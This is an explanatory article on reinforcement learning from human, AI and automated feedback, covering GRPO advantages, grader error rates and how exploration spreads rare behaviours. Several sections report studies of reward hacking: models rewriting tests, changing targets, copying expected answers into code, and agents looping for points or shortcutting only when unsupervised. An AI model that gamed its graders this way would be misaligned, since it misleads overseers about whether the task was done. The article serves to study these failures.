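# Exploration and Unreliable Feedback in Reinforcement Learning from Human and AI Graders

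## How training on feedback works and where it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned the most. For a language model, the action is a piece of text, such as an answer, a proof, or a program. Developers apply reinforcement learning after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and, usually, to follow instructions by imitating examples. It requires only a way to score answers, which is often easier than writing good ones for the model to imitate, and it leaves the model free to find answers that nobody wrote down.

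The best-known version of training on feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare outputs and a second model learns to predict their preferences. A newer version replaces this second model with a program that checks the answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) traces the newer version's spread to two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Both versions use the same training loop. The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The starting policy is the model before reinforcement learning begins. The grader is whatever assigns the reward.

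### One training step

One prompt in Lambert's book is to find the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The policy might produce eight outputs, which differ because sampling is random. Several list the primes correctly and reach 77, one omits 13, and another counts 1 as a prime and reaches 78. Exploration means drawing outputs that the policy does not already favour. Without it, every output would be the same and there would be nothing to compare.

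The grader then scores each output, here with 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. An algorithm converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each output did than the others. The training software adjusts the model's weights to make outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. An advantage of zero changes nothing. The updated policy then generates the next batch of outputs.

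A widely used rule for the conversion is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier practice trained an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the other outputs to the same prompt as the yardstick. If $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, an output $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

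$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Suppose the grader accepts one output of eight. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1 \times 7}/8 \approx 0.33$. The accepted output gets $(1 - 0.125)/0.33 \approx 2.65$, and each of the seven rejected ones gets about −0.38. If the grader accepts six of eight, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted output gets only 0.58 and each rejected one −1.73. (Code that divides by seven rather than eight when it computes the standard deviation gives 2.47 and 0.54 for the accepted outputs. The pattern is the same.)

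A lone success concentrates the upward push on one output but does not make the total update larger. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that a group's update is exactly the standard deviation of its rewards multiplied by a contrast between the accepted and rejected outputs. The standard deviation is 0.33 with one acceptance and 0.43 with six, and it peaks at 0.5 with an even split. When six outputs are accepted, each accepted output gets about a fifth of the upward push that a lone success gets.

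If all eight outputs pass or all eight fail, the standard deviation is zero and the group contributes no update. Bay and Yearick calculate that this would happen to 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which lowers the lone success to 0.875 and each of the six successes to 0.25. Lambert points out that the prompts that lose weight include hard ones where a few outputs finally got the answer, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

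This arithmetic is the same whether or not the grader was right. An output that leaves out 2 and 7 but counts 9 as a prime also reaches 77. If it is the only one of the eight to reach 77, a checker that compares final answers gives it an advantage of 2.65, the same as a flawless solution would have received. GRPO with a single end-of-output score also assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the output, so the claim that 9 is prime gets the same reinforcement as the correct additions around it. *DeepSeekMath* says current methods "fully TRUST the signal of the reward function", and adds that nobody can ensure the signal is always reliable on very complex tasks.

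### What each kind of grader can observe

Human raters can apply knowledge and judgement that no one has written into a rule, but they can only judge what they see. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people rated flat renderings of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object, because that looked like a grasp on the screen. The paper distinguishes mistakes caused by haste or inattention, which better working conditions can reduce, from two problems it calls fundamental: people cannot judge some difficult work well even with unlimited time, and confident or flattering text can mislead them. Human ratings are also too expensive to collect for every output of a long training run. Lambert puts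 the cost of a single comparison at a dollar or more.

Developers use **reward models** largely to avoid that cost. A reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns one number. In the standard design, developers fit it to pairs of outputs that people have compared, so that the probability of preferring output 1 to output 2 is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the outputs' scores and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A score gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of preference and a gap of 3 to 95%. Only gaps are meaningful, so a score of 5 on its own doesn't indicate quality. The model scores the text using patterns that separated preferred from rejected text in its training data, without access to the facts that an answer describes. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, that data covered 33,000 prompts. A reward model still returns a number for any text, including text unlike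 anything the raters compared.

**AI judges** are general language models that receive written instructions, one or more outputs to judge, and sometimes a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria for the particular prompt). Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt requesting suggestions of museum artifacts. The rubric requires exactly five artifacts, which a judge can check by counting, and a description of each one's historical significance, which a judge without tools can check only against what it learned in training. A judgement costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. For example, an AI judge may rate its own outputs above those of other models.

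An error is random if, once we know whether the output is good, its probability doesn't depend on anything else about the prompt or output. An error is systematic if it correlates with some other property of the prompt or output, such as length or a confident tone, which a policy can learn to produce. Lambert's rule is only rough, since human errors are often systematic too. Casper and colleagues note that annotators' mistakes can be correlated, for example when instructions lead many of them to favour evasive answers.

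**Automatic tests** execute code or compare answers. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the usual reward, which is 1 if the output is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Fatigue and flattery don't affect such a test, but it covers only what its designer chose to check. The prime-number checker extracts the final answer and ignores the reasoning. Lambert's code example tests a Fibonacci function on three inputs, 0, 1 and 10, so a function that merely looked up the three expected results would pass. Lambert writes that most projects with such tests don't use a learned reward model, because models are robust to over-optimization in these domains. That may be true for arithmetic with a unique answer, but for code it can be true only to the extent that the tests are hard to pass without solving the task.

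### True reward and the two error rates

The true reward of an output is the score it would get from a correct and complete evaluation. If that evaluation covers the reasoning, the solution that counts 9 as a prime has a true reward of 0 and a grader's score of 1. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a stark example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The goal was to finish the race, but the game awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

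*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* shows that a score can agree closely with the true reward and still allow this. The paper calls two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected value of one while lowering that of the other. Over the set of all policies that choose at random among actions, two reward functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, which makes it useless for training. This theoretical result does not show that training will find the harmful change. It also depends on allowing every policy. Useful unhackable pairs always exist within a finite set of policies, so it matters which policies training can actually reach.

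When a grader either accepts or rejects each output, its false positive rate is the share of bad outputs it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of good outputs it rejects. Suppose a grader has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10%, and it grades 1,000 outputs to a prompt that the policy gets right half the time. The grader accepts 450 of the 500 good outputs and 25 of the 500 bad ones, so about 5% of the outputs it accepts are bad.

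On a hard prompt that the policy gets right once in a hundred tries, 10 of 1,000 outputs are good and 990 are bad. With the same error rates as before, the grader accepts 9 of the good outputs and about 50 of the bad ones, so roughly 85% of the outputs it accepts are bad.

This is a problem for the group of eight. If the errors are independent, about 62% of groups on the hard prompt contain no accepted output and produce no update. Another 31% contain exactly one, which receives the advantage of 2.65. On such prompts, the largest advantage therefore goes mostly to outputs the grader accepted by mistake. Over many groups, these mistakes may cancel out or add up to a new behavior, depending on whether they have anything in common.

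### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Two quantities describe how far the trained policy is from the starting policy. The density ratio of a single output is its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. For example, an answer whose probability rose from 1% to 20% during training has a density ratio of 20.

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) summarises the whole distribution. It is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio over outputs drawn from the trained policy:

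$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible outputs, with starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and training brings both to 0.5. The density ratios are 0.56 and 5, so the KL divergence is $0.5 \ln 0.56 + 0.5 \ln 5 \approx 0.51$. The divergence would be zero if training had not changed the policy.

KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when the density ratio for one output is very large. For example, if the probability of an odd output rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, and all other probabilities shrink in proportion, that output's density ratio is 10,000. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, less than a sixth of the value in the example with two outputs.

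GRPO restrains changes to the policy in two ways. The first is clipping, which removes the incentive to push a token's probability more than a set fraction, often 20%, away from its value when the policy generated the batch. Clipping doesn't limit the total change over many batches. A token whose probability rose by 20% in each of twenty batches would end up 38 times as likely as at the start. Lambert also notes that many projects make only one update per batch, in which case clipping never takes effect. The second is a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from a reference policy, normally the starting policy. *DeepSeekMath* used one update per batch and a penalty coefficient of 0.04, so of the two, only the penalty had an effect.

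### Why exploration is both necessary and risky

Some developers remove the KL penalty entirely. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve mathematics problems with software tools, omits it "to facilitate exploration" and also loosens the clipping for low-probability tokens. Exploration matters because an update can only strengthen outputs that the policy has actually produced, so a policy that keeps producing the same kinds of output has nothing better to learn from. *DeepSeekMath* compared two otherwise similar methods that trained a small model only on correct answers, sampled either from the starting policy or from the policy as it changed. The two did about equally well early on, but the method that sampled from the changing policy later did clearly better.

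The same paper warns that, as training progresses, the old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. Both observations have the same cause: the policy's outputs change during training. The new outputs are worth learning from because they differ from earlier ones, but they also differ from the outputs used to build and test the grader. People can check a few of the new outputs, while the grader scores all of them and every score affects the policy update.

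A policy needs to explore far enough to find better behaviour, but exploration also produces the outputs on which its grader is least tested.

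## How exploration moves a model away from its starting behaviour

An elegant proof or a clever way of cheating affects the weights only after the policy happens to produce it and the grader scores it. How long that takes depends on how rare the behaviour is and how many samples the run draws.

### The chance of seeing a rare behaviour

Let $p$ be the probability that a single output shows some behaviour, and suppose that outputs are independent. One output lacks the behaviour with probability $1-p$, and all of $N$ outputs lack it with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

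$$1-(1-p)^N$$

For a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 outputs, this gives:

| Outputs sampled | Chance of at least one appearance |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

Training runs easily reach the bottom of this table. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to operate simulated everyday apps, drawing 2,880 attempts at each of 90 steps, or 259,200 in total. A behaviour with a one-in-10,000 chance per attempt would appear about 26 times in that many attempts. Someone who read 300 outputs of the starting policy beforehand would have a 3% chance of seeing it at least once.

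GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures, so a behaviour can appear without producing a useful update. Pu and colleagues give the chance that a group of $n$ outputs is mixed as $1-p^n-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the success rate on the task. At a success rate of 5%, this chance is 34% for groups of eight and 81% for groups of 32. When they trained their agent with groups of eight instead of 32, its task completion rate was 16.4 percentage points lower, though some of that loss may come from drawing a quarter as many samples.

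### How a rare output becomes a common one

Suppose that every reinforcement doubles the odds of a behaviour. If the behaviour starts in one of every 10,000 outputs, the policy needs about 10,000 samples on average to produce it the first time. The second appearance takes about 5,000 more, the third about 2,500, and so on. After 14 reinforcements, the behaviour appears in 62% of outputs. The whole process takes about 20,000 samples, half of them needed to produce the first appearance.

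Real updates are less regular, but a toy model from Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, has the same feedback loop. The policy chooses among three actions, and each training step changes an action's underlying score in proportion to its probability times its advantage. Two actions with the same reward have the same advantage, so the one that starts out more common gets the larger update. Geodesic proves that if the third action has a lower reward, the more common of the two becomes ever more likely relative to the other.

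The same model can describe a choice between honest work, which succeeds on 80% of tasks, and a hack that always earns full reward. Early on, when nearly every attempt fails, the average reward is close to zero, so the advantage is about 0.8 for honest work and 1 for the hack. Honest work then gains on the hack as long as it is more than 1.25 times as common. Once honest work dominates, the average reward approaches 0.8, which leaves honest work with an advantage near zero and the hack with 0.2. With enough further training, the hack takes over. The starting policy determines what the trained model learns first, and a developer who stops training early enough may never see the hack take over.

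Those dynamics assume exact averages. When Geodesic simulated training on small samples instead, runs from the same starting point ended in different places, depending on the samples drawn in the first few steps. Geodesic notes that none of this proves that language models behave the same way.

### What widens and narrows the search

The simplest control on exploration is temperature, $\tau$, which divides the model's raw token scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. This raises the odds between any two tokens to the power $1/\tau$. If one token is 100 times as likely as its only alternative at $\tau = 1$, the alternative has a chance of about 1%. That chance rises to 4.4% at $\tau = 1.5$ and falls to 0.05% at $\tau = 0.6$. Temperature has this effect at every token, even where a different choice would make no interesting difference to the response.

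Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\log \pi(v)$$

A policy's entropy is zero when it always makes the same choice. Entropy usually falls during training, and some of the fall is unavoidable. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the highest possible entropy goes down as expected reward goes up, once the policy beats uniform guessing. Take a prompt with 1,000 possible outputs, ten of them correct. The maximum entropy over outputs (using natural logarithms) is 5.3 for a policy that is right half the time, 3.1 for one that is right 90% of the time, and 2.3 for one that is always right. The last policy reaches 2.3 by using all ten correct outputs equally often, so a policy that ends near zero has lost variety that accuracy didn't require it to lose.

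Pu and colleagues compared two 90-step runs, one with a small KL penalty and one without. The runs learned almost identically for the first half. After about step 70, the token-level entropy of the run without the penalty collapsed to 0.038, and its score on development tasks stalled at 81.6. The other run kept an entropy of 0.217 and reached 87.3. *AgentMath*, by contrast, dropped the KL penalty to encourage exploration. To explain such differences, Pu and colleagues argue that a recipe with plenty of fresh problems can do without the penalty, whereas their agent reused the same 90 tasks at every step.

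Developers can also reward entropy directly by adding a bonus to the objective. The size of the bonus is hard to get right for long outputs. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) attributes this to the bonus amplifying huge numbers of tokens with near-zero probability. If the bonus made one token in a thousand nonsensical, 90% of 100-token answers would still contain no nonsensical tokens, compared with fewer than 1% of 5,000-token answers.

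Novelty rewards pay for unfamiliar outputs or observations, and a policy can hack them like any other reward. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ for an observation that the agent has already made $N$ times. The agent in its example can either inspect something informative or keep a random display running. Over a long enough period, the policy that earns the most bonus never inspects anything, because the display keeps producing new labels. The survey Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns of a similar problem in text, where a model can raise its novelty score by writing incoherently. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) caps the bonus and pays it only for correct answers. In practice "correct" means that the grader accepted the answer, so this protects against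 nonsense but not against a varied set of exploits. (Other methods pay a bonus where a reward model is uncertain.)

Two methods from 2026 change the advantage itself. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, multiply GRPO's advantage by a weight that depends on how many outputs in the group use the same strategy:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{f_i^{\alpha}}\cdot A_i^{\text{GRPO}}$$

Here $f_i$ is the number of outputs that share output $i$'s strategy, according to a larger language model, and $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the effect. Suppose six of eight outputs solve a quadratic equation, five with the quadratic formula and one by factoring. GRPO gives each of the six an advantage of 0.58. With $\alpha = 1$, the factoring solution keeps its advantage of 0.58, and each of the other five drops to 0.12.

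Hu and colleagues scored models by the average height of the curve that plots success against the number of attempts allowed. With up to 64 attempts at problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.131 before reinforcement learning and 0.116 after ordinary GRPO. Their version of the model scored 0.160. The gains in physics and medicine were much smaller.

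The other method optimises the best score among $K$ attempts rather than the average score. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, use the advantage

$$A_i = u_i - v_i$$

where $u_i$ is the average best score over all sets of $K$ sampled outputs that include output $i$, and $v_i$ is the average over all sets of $K$ that leave it out. With eight outputs and $K=2$, a lone success gets an advantage of 1. If six of the eight succeed, each success gets only 1/21, since almost any pair already contains a correct answer. The lone success thus gets 21 times as much, compared with less than five times under GRPO. Relative to the closest earlier method, the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts rose by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With only a few attempts, plain GRPO remained competitive.

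Both methods favour rare accepted outputs, which is useful if the grader is right. An exploit is also a rare accepted output when it first appears, so both methods would favour it too. Both teams tested how often models reached known answers, but neither measured whether its method favoured exploits. Yang and colleagues also describe search methods that branch where the model is uncertain and curricula that begin close to a finished solution, but they found little evidence comparing these approaches.

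### Does training find new solutions or sharpen old ones?

Researchers disagree about how far exploration moves a model from its starting behaviour. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, pass@1 should rise and pass@k for large $k$ should not change.

The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Their trained models scored higher than the starting models at $k=1$, but lower once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at $k=128$. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The team read the models' reasoning on the hardest grade-school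 problems they had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the starting model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. In their experiments, imitating a stronger model's outputs did add new solutions.

The 2025 ProRL paper took the other side, arguing that starting models catch up with their RL-trained versions only in specialised domains where they were already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can substantially expand reasoning elsewhere. The project gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model extended training, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference policy to keep it exploring.

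In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) then checked the ProRL models question by question, using up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. The second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Sampling luck alone would have produced about as many gains as losses. The ProRL argument gets some support from the 39 gains outside mathematics, but there were 113 losses there. Sharpening alone can greatly raise single-attempt accuracy. On one graph-colouring task, training raised it from 12% to 96%, yet both models solved every question when they had 2,048 attempts.

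Later results haven't settled the matter:

- In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633.
- *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports no detectable gain from GRPO on programs that combine three or four operations. Training even raised the log-probability of incorrect programs three times as fast as that of correct ones, so it wasn't sharpening in the usual sense either.
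- In *KARL* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, the trained policy's best of two attempts beat the starting policy's best of 16.
- Pu and colleagues' agent completed 86.9% of test tasks in a single attempt, while the starting policy completed 58.9% with its best of four.

The agent results are impressive, but they are compared with the best of only four or 16 attempts, so they can't refute Yue and colleagues, whose curves cross at much larger numbers of attempts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) uses a larger budget and finds that some problems the starting policy failed in all 256 attempts become solvable during training. Retrying with the starting policy would have solved some of them anyway, since a problem with a true success rate of 1 in 256 goes unsolved in 256 attempts 37% of the time. A second experiment provides stronger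 evidence, because training only on the hardest problems, those with no successes in eight attempts, raised pass@256 above the starting policy's level on difficult benchmarks.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. If a solution needs ten steps and the policy gets each right half the time, it completes the solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it succeeds about 35% of the time. The starting policy could already do each step, but it completed all ten so rarely that the full solution is new in practice.

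The loss of solutions may also be partly reversible. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), models trained on an arithmetic puzzle mostly stopped starting their solutions in certain ways, but could still finish those solutions when given the first steps. Interventions on those steps restored up to 38% of the range of solutions without reducing pass@1. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends that developers track three separate goals: preserving rare solutions, sharpening reliable ones and discovering new ones.

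On balance, sharpening describes most of the mathematics results on open models of up to 32 billion parameters. There are better signs of discovery in agents and on very hard problems. But sharpening can still be a problem when graders are unreliable. A model gives at least a tiny probability to almost every possible text, so an exploit that rises from one output in 10,000 to one in two would count as sharpening.

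### How the starting policy selects the shortcut

If rare behaviours compound, small changes to the starting policy should strongly affect which shortcuts training finds. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Countdown-Code* with a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model edits two files, one for the solution and one containing the test. It can solve the puzzle, change the target number, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The grader rewards a passed test, and the researchers separately check the arithmetic to obtain the true reward.

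The researchers first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight openly available models. Only two learned to cheat, and the others improved at the puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every example that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but within 100 steps many had begun to exploit the test. Two models that had not learned to cheat in the first experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, cheated in more than 96% of final evaluations. Llama3.1-8B almost never cheated despite training on the same examples, so exposure to cheating doesn't fully explain the results.

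Fine-tuning did more than introduce cheating, so comparing tuned and untuned models can't isolate the cause on its own, but two further experiments help. When the team removed the cheating examples and repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the true reward reached 0.78, the highest of any condition. With the set size fixed at 2,000 examples, raising the share of cheating examples from 5% to 10% or 20% made three smaller models start cheating sooner.

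The examples also influenced how the models cheated. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number. The source of the examples may also matter. According to Khalifa and colleagues, o4-mini cheated when it couldn't find a correct solution. A student that copies this habit will cheat mainly on hard puzzles, where there are few honest successes to reinforce instead.

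Some of this cheating carried over to other tasks. The researchers gave the models HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that an AI monitor flagged as cheating rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. The models cheated differently here, by copying expected answers from the visible tests into their code. The monitor agreed with human labels only moderately to substantially, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the increases are large.

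A policy can also settle on a shortcut because it never tries anything else. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid worlds described in text. One was a boat race, similar to CoastRunners but smaller, in which the agent earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. The trained models moved back and forth over a single arrow. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions earned about 22 points from the grader and a true reward near zero, whereas full laps would have earned about 50. Before training, none of the models showed a gap between the grader's score and the true reward. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models settled on the first rewarding strategy they found and never sampled a lap.

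That may be only part of the explanation. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps with no training on the game, for a true reward of 48.4. The grader gave it 24.1 points, hardly more than the back-and-forth trick earned. If those scores are comparable, sampling a few laps would have done little to change the smaller models' behaviour, and whichever strategy was more common at the start would tend to prevail, as in Geodesic's model.

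### Does more exploration lead to more reward hacking?

Very few studies have tested this directly. Çağatan and Zhao did so in another grid world, where a short path crosses a tile and agents lose points for stepping on it only when a supervisor is present. They wanted agents to avoid the tile at all times. A prompt that told the model to consider unexplored regions made it explore more at first, but it still settled on the shortcut once it found it. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 made no difference to the shortcuts in either world, and a coefficient of 0.1 produced incoherent text.

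These experiments tested only weak forms of exploration. Every run used groups of four, and a strategy with a 1% chance per attempt appears in only about 4% of such groups. The experiments don't show what would have happened with groups of 32. Exploration could also have only a limited effect in the supervisor game, because crossing the tile without a supervisor earns more from the grader. Even if the policy had tried every path, the reward would still favour that one.

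Wider sampling makes training more likely to find both rare exploits and rare honest solutions. More exploration will probably increase hacking if the exploit scores higher but is rare at the start, and could reduce hacking if honest solutions score at least as well but start out rarer than the exploit. How often sampling exposes a flaw may also help predict which flaw training exploits first. Countdown-Code would be a good place to test these predictions, because its true reward is exact and takes little compute. Khalifa and colleagues varied the starting policy there, but not the group size or the sampling temperature during training.

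## How often human and AI graders are wrong

Training makes a rare output common only if the grader rewards it, so a grader's mistakes help determine where exploration leads. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of automatically computed rewards for language models. Programs that compare final answers mostly reject correct work, test suites often pass faulty programs, and language models that act as judges tend to accept too much. Each pattern has exceptions, which depend on what the grader checks and who built it. For a few graders, the survey gives both error rates:

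| Grader | Material | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model as verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Test sets with artificially corrupted wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Weak AI judge with a rubric | Medical answers | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak AI judge with a rubric | Science answers | 19.8% | 4.4% |

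Most of these rows come from different studies, and the rubric judge was compared with a panel of stronger models, so the rows don't form a ranking. The two MATH-500 rows come from the same study, so they can be compared. On the earlier hard prompt, where only 10 of 1,000 outputs are good, the answer checker would accept about 9 good outputs and no bad ones, while the language model would accept about 8 good outputs and 333 bad ones.

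### Answer checkers and test suites

Most answer checkers compare final answers using hand-written rules. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on problems from four mathematics datasets, using GPT-4o labels that closely matched human ones. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and as few as 78% on a harder dataset. A checker that doesn't treat 180 minutes as equal to 3 hours, for example, will mark a correct answer wrong. On general science questions, Gupta and Joshi report that checkers accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

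Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, studied only answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. They collected 226,000 of these by having a 7-billion-parameter model answer each problem in a version of Big-Math four times. Two language models both judged 38.5% of the rejected answers to be correct. The researchers checked 200 of those by hand and found that the models had misjudged one. The most common cause of wrongful rejection was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

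The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, so it isn't the false negative rate. This version of the dataset has about 250,000 problems, or roughly a million answers. If the checker correctly accepted most of the others, it rejected about one correct answer in ten, which is close to the MATH-500 figure.

*General-Reasoner* (2025) reports a much worse result for questions from many subjects. Of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judged correct, a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2%, while a verifier model trained for the project accepted 78.7%. Lists and free text were the hardest to check. Gemini may have marked some wrong answers as correct, in which case the rule-based checker's acceptance rate for correct answers is higher than 22.2%.

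A checker's settings can affect its accuracy as much as its design does. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of mathematically equivalent rewrites of the reference answer. One configuration also produced an unusual false positive, accepting answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. Sometimes the reference itself is wrong, as are 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, the set of programming problems that Khalifa and colleagues used.

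Test suites usually err in the other direction, accepting wrong programs because they cover only some inputs. According to Gupta and Joshi, expanding HumanEval's tests eightyfold lowered measured success rates by up to 19% to 29%. For MBPP, another set of programming problems, the original tests accept 15% of the programs that an extended suite rejects. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the extended suite had rejected some correct programs.

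A deliberate search finds more gaps in the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real software, an attacker that could revise its attempts found a known-incorrect repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks. This is the share of tasks with an exploitable gap, and ordinary programs will hit those gaps less often. Asking a language model to write more tests does not easily solve the problem, because in the same audit such tests were defective 62% of the time and rejected even the reference repair.

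Formal proof checking has a related weakness. The proof checker Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the problem its writer intended.

### AI judges

A language model can recognise that 180 minutes is 3 hours, so some developers use one to back up a rule-based answer checker. Huang and colleagues consulted a verifier model only when the rules had rejected an answer. The combination accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were still correct. But the answers that reached the model were difficult, and one 7-billion-parameter verifier accepted 59% of the correct ones. Of the answers it accepted, 21% were wrong.

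AI judges often reward appearance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated software from 1 to 5. It gave too much credit for descriptive names, clean structure and comments, and too little weight to defects that matter only when the code runs. An automatic optimiser once replaced the judge's instructions with a placeholder, which led the surrounding software to record a 3 for everything. The average distance from the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because the judge's scattered 4s and 5s had been further off than a constant 3. This is a field report on 54 code repositories, and another model produced the reference scores for 39 of them, so it is more useful as an example of leniency than as a measurement of it.

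Some AI judges accept near-empty answers, such as a single punctuation mark. Huang and colleagues found this kind of weakness in verifiers that write out their reasoning, including some that grade ordinary answers accurately. A low error rate on a fixed test set therefore doesn't show that a judge will stay accurate when a policy is trained to produce answers the judge accepts.

Rubrics narrow each judgement but don't always make it easy. Gupta and Joshi report that 18 judges had balanced accuracies between 56% and 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on good and bad items, so guessing would give 50%. Not all graders are lenient. AceMath-7B-RM, the reward model in the table above, rejects 39% of correct answers and accepts almost no wrong ones.

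### Human raters

Human error rates are harder to measure, because people often grade work that has no reference answer. Anthropic-HH is a widely used dataset of human choices between two replies. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared these choices with those of eight highly ranked reward models. In 7% of cases, none of the models agreed with the human label, and in another 19%, only one to three did.

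Reward models can be wrong too, so Yeh and colleagues also had three people relabel 160 of the comparisons. In one, a user had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. One reply suggested a dog bed and toys, and the other suggested asking the dog. The original label favoured asking the dog. In some cases, all eight reward models and most of the new annotators disagreed with the original label, and the team attributed 64% of these cases to mislabelling.

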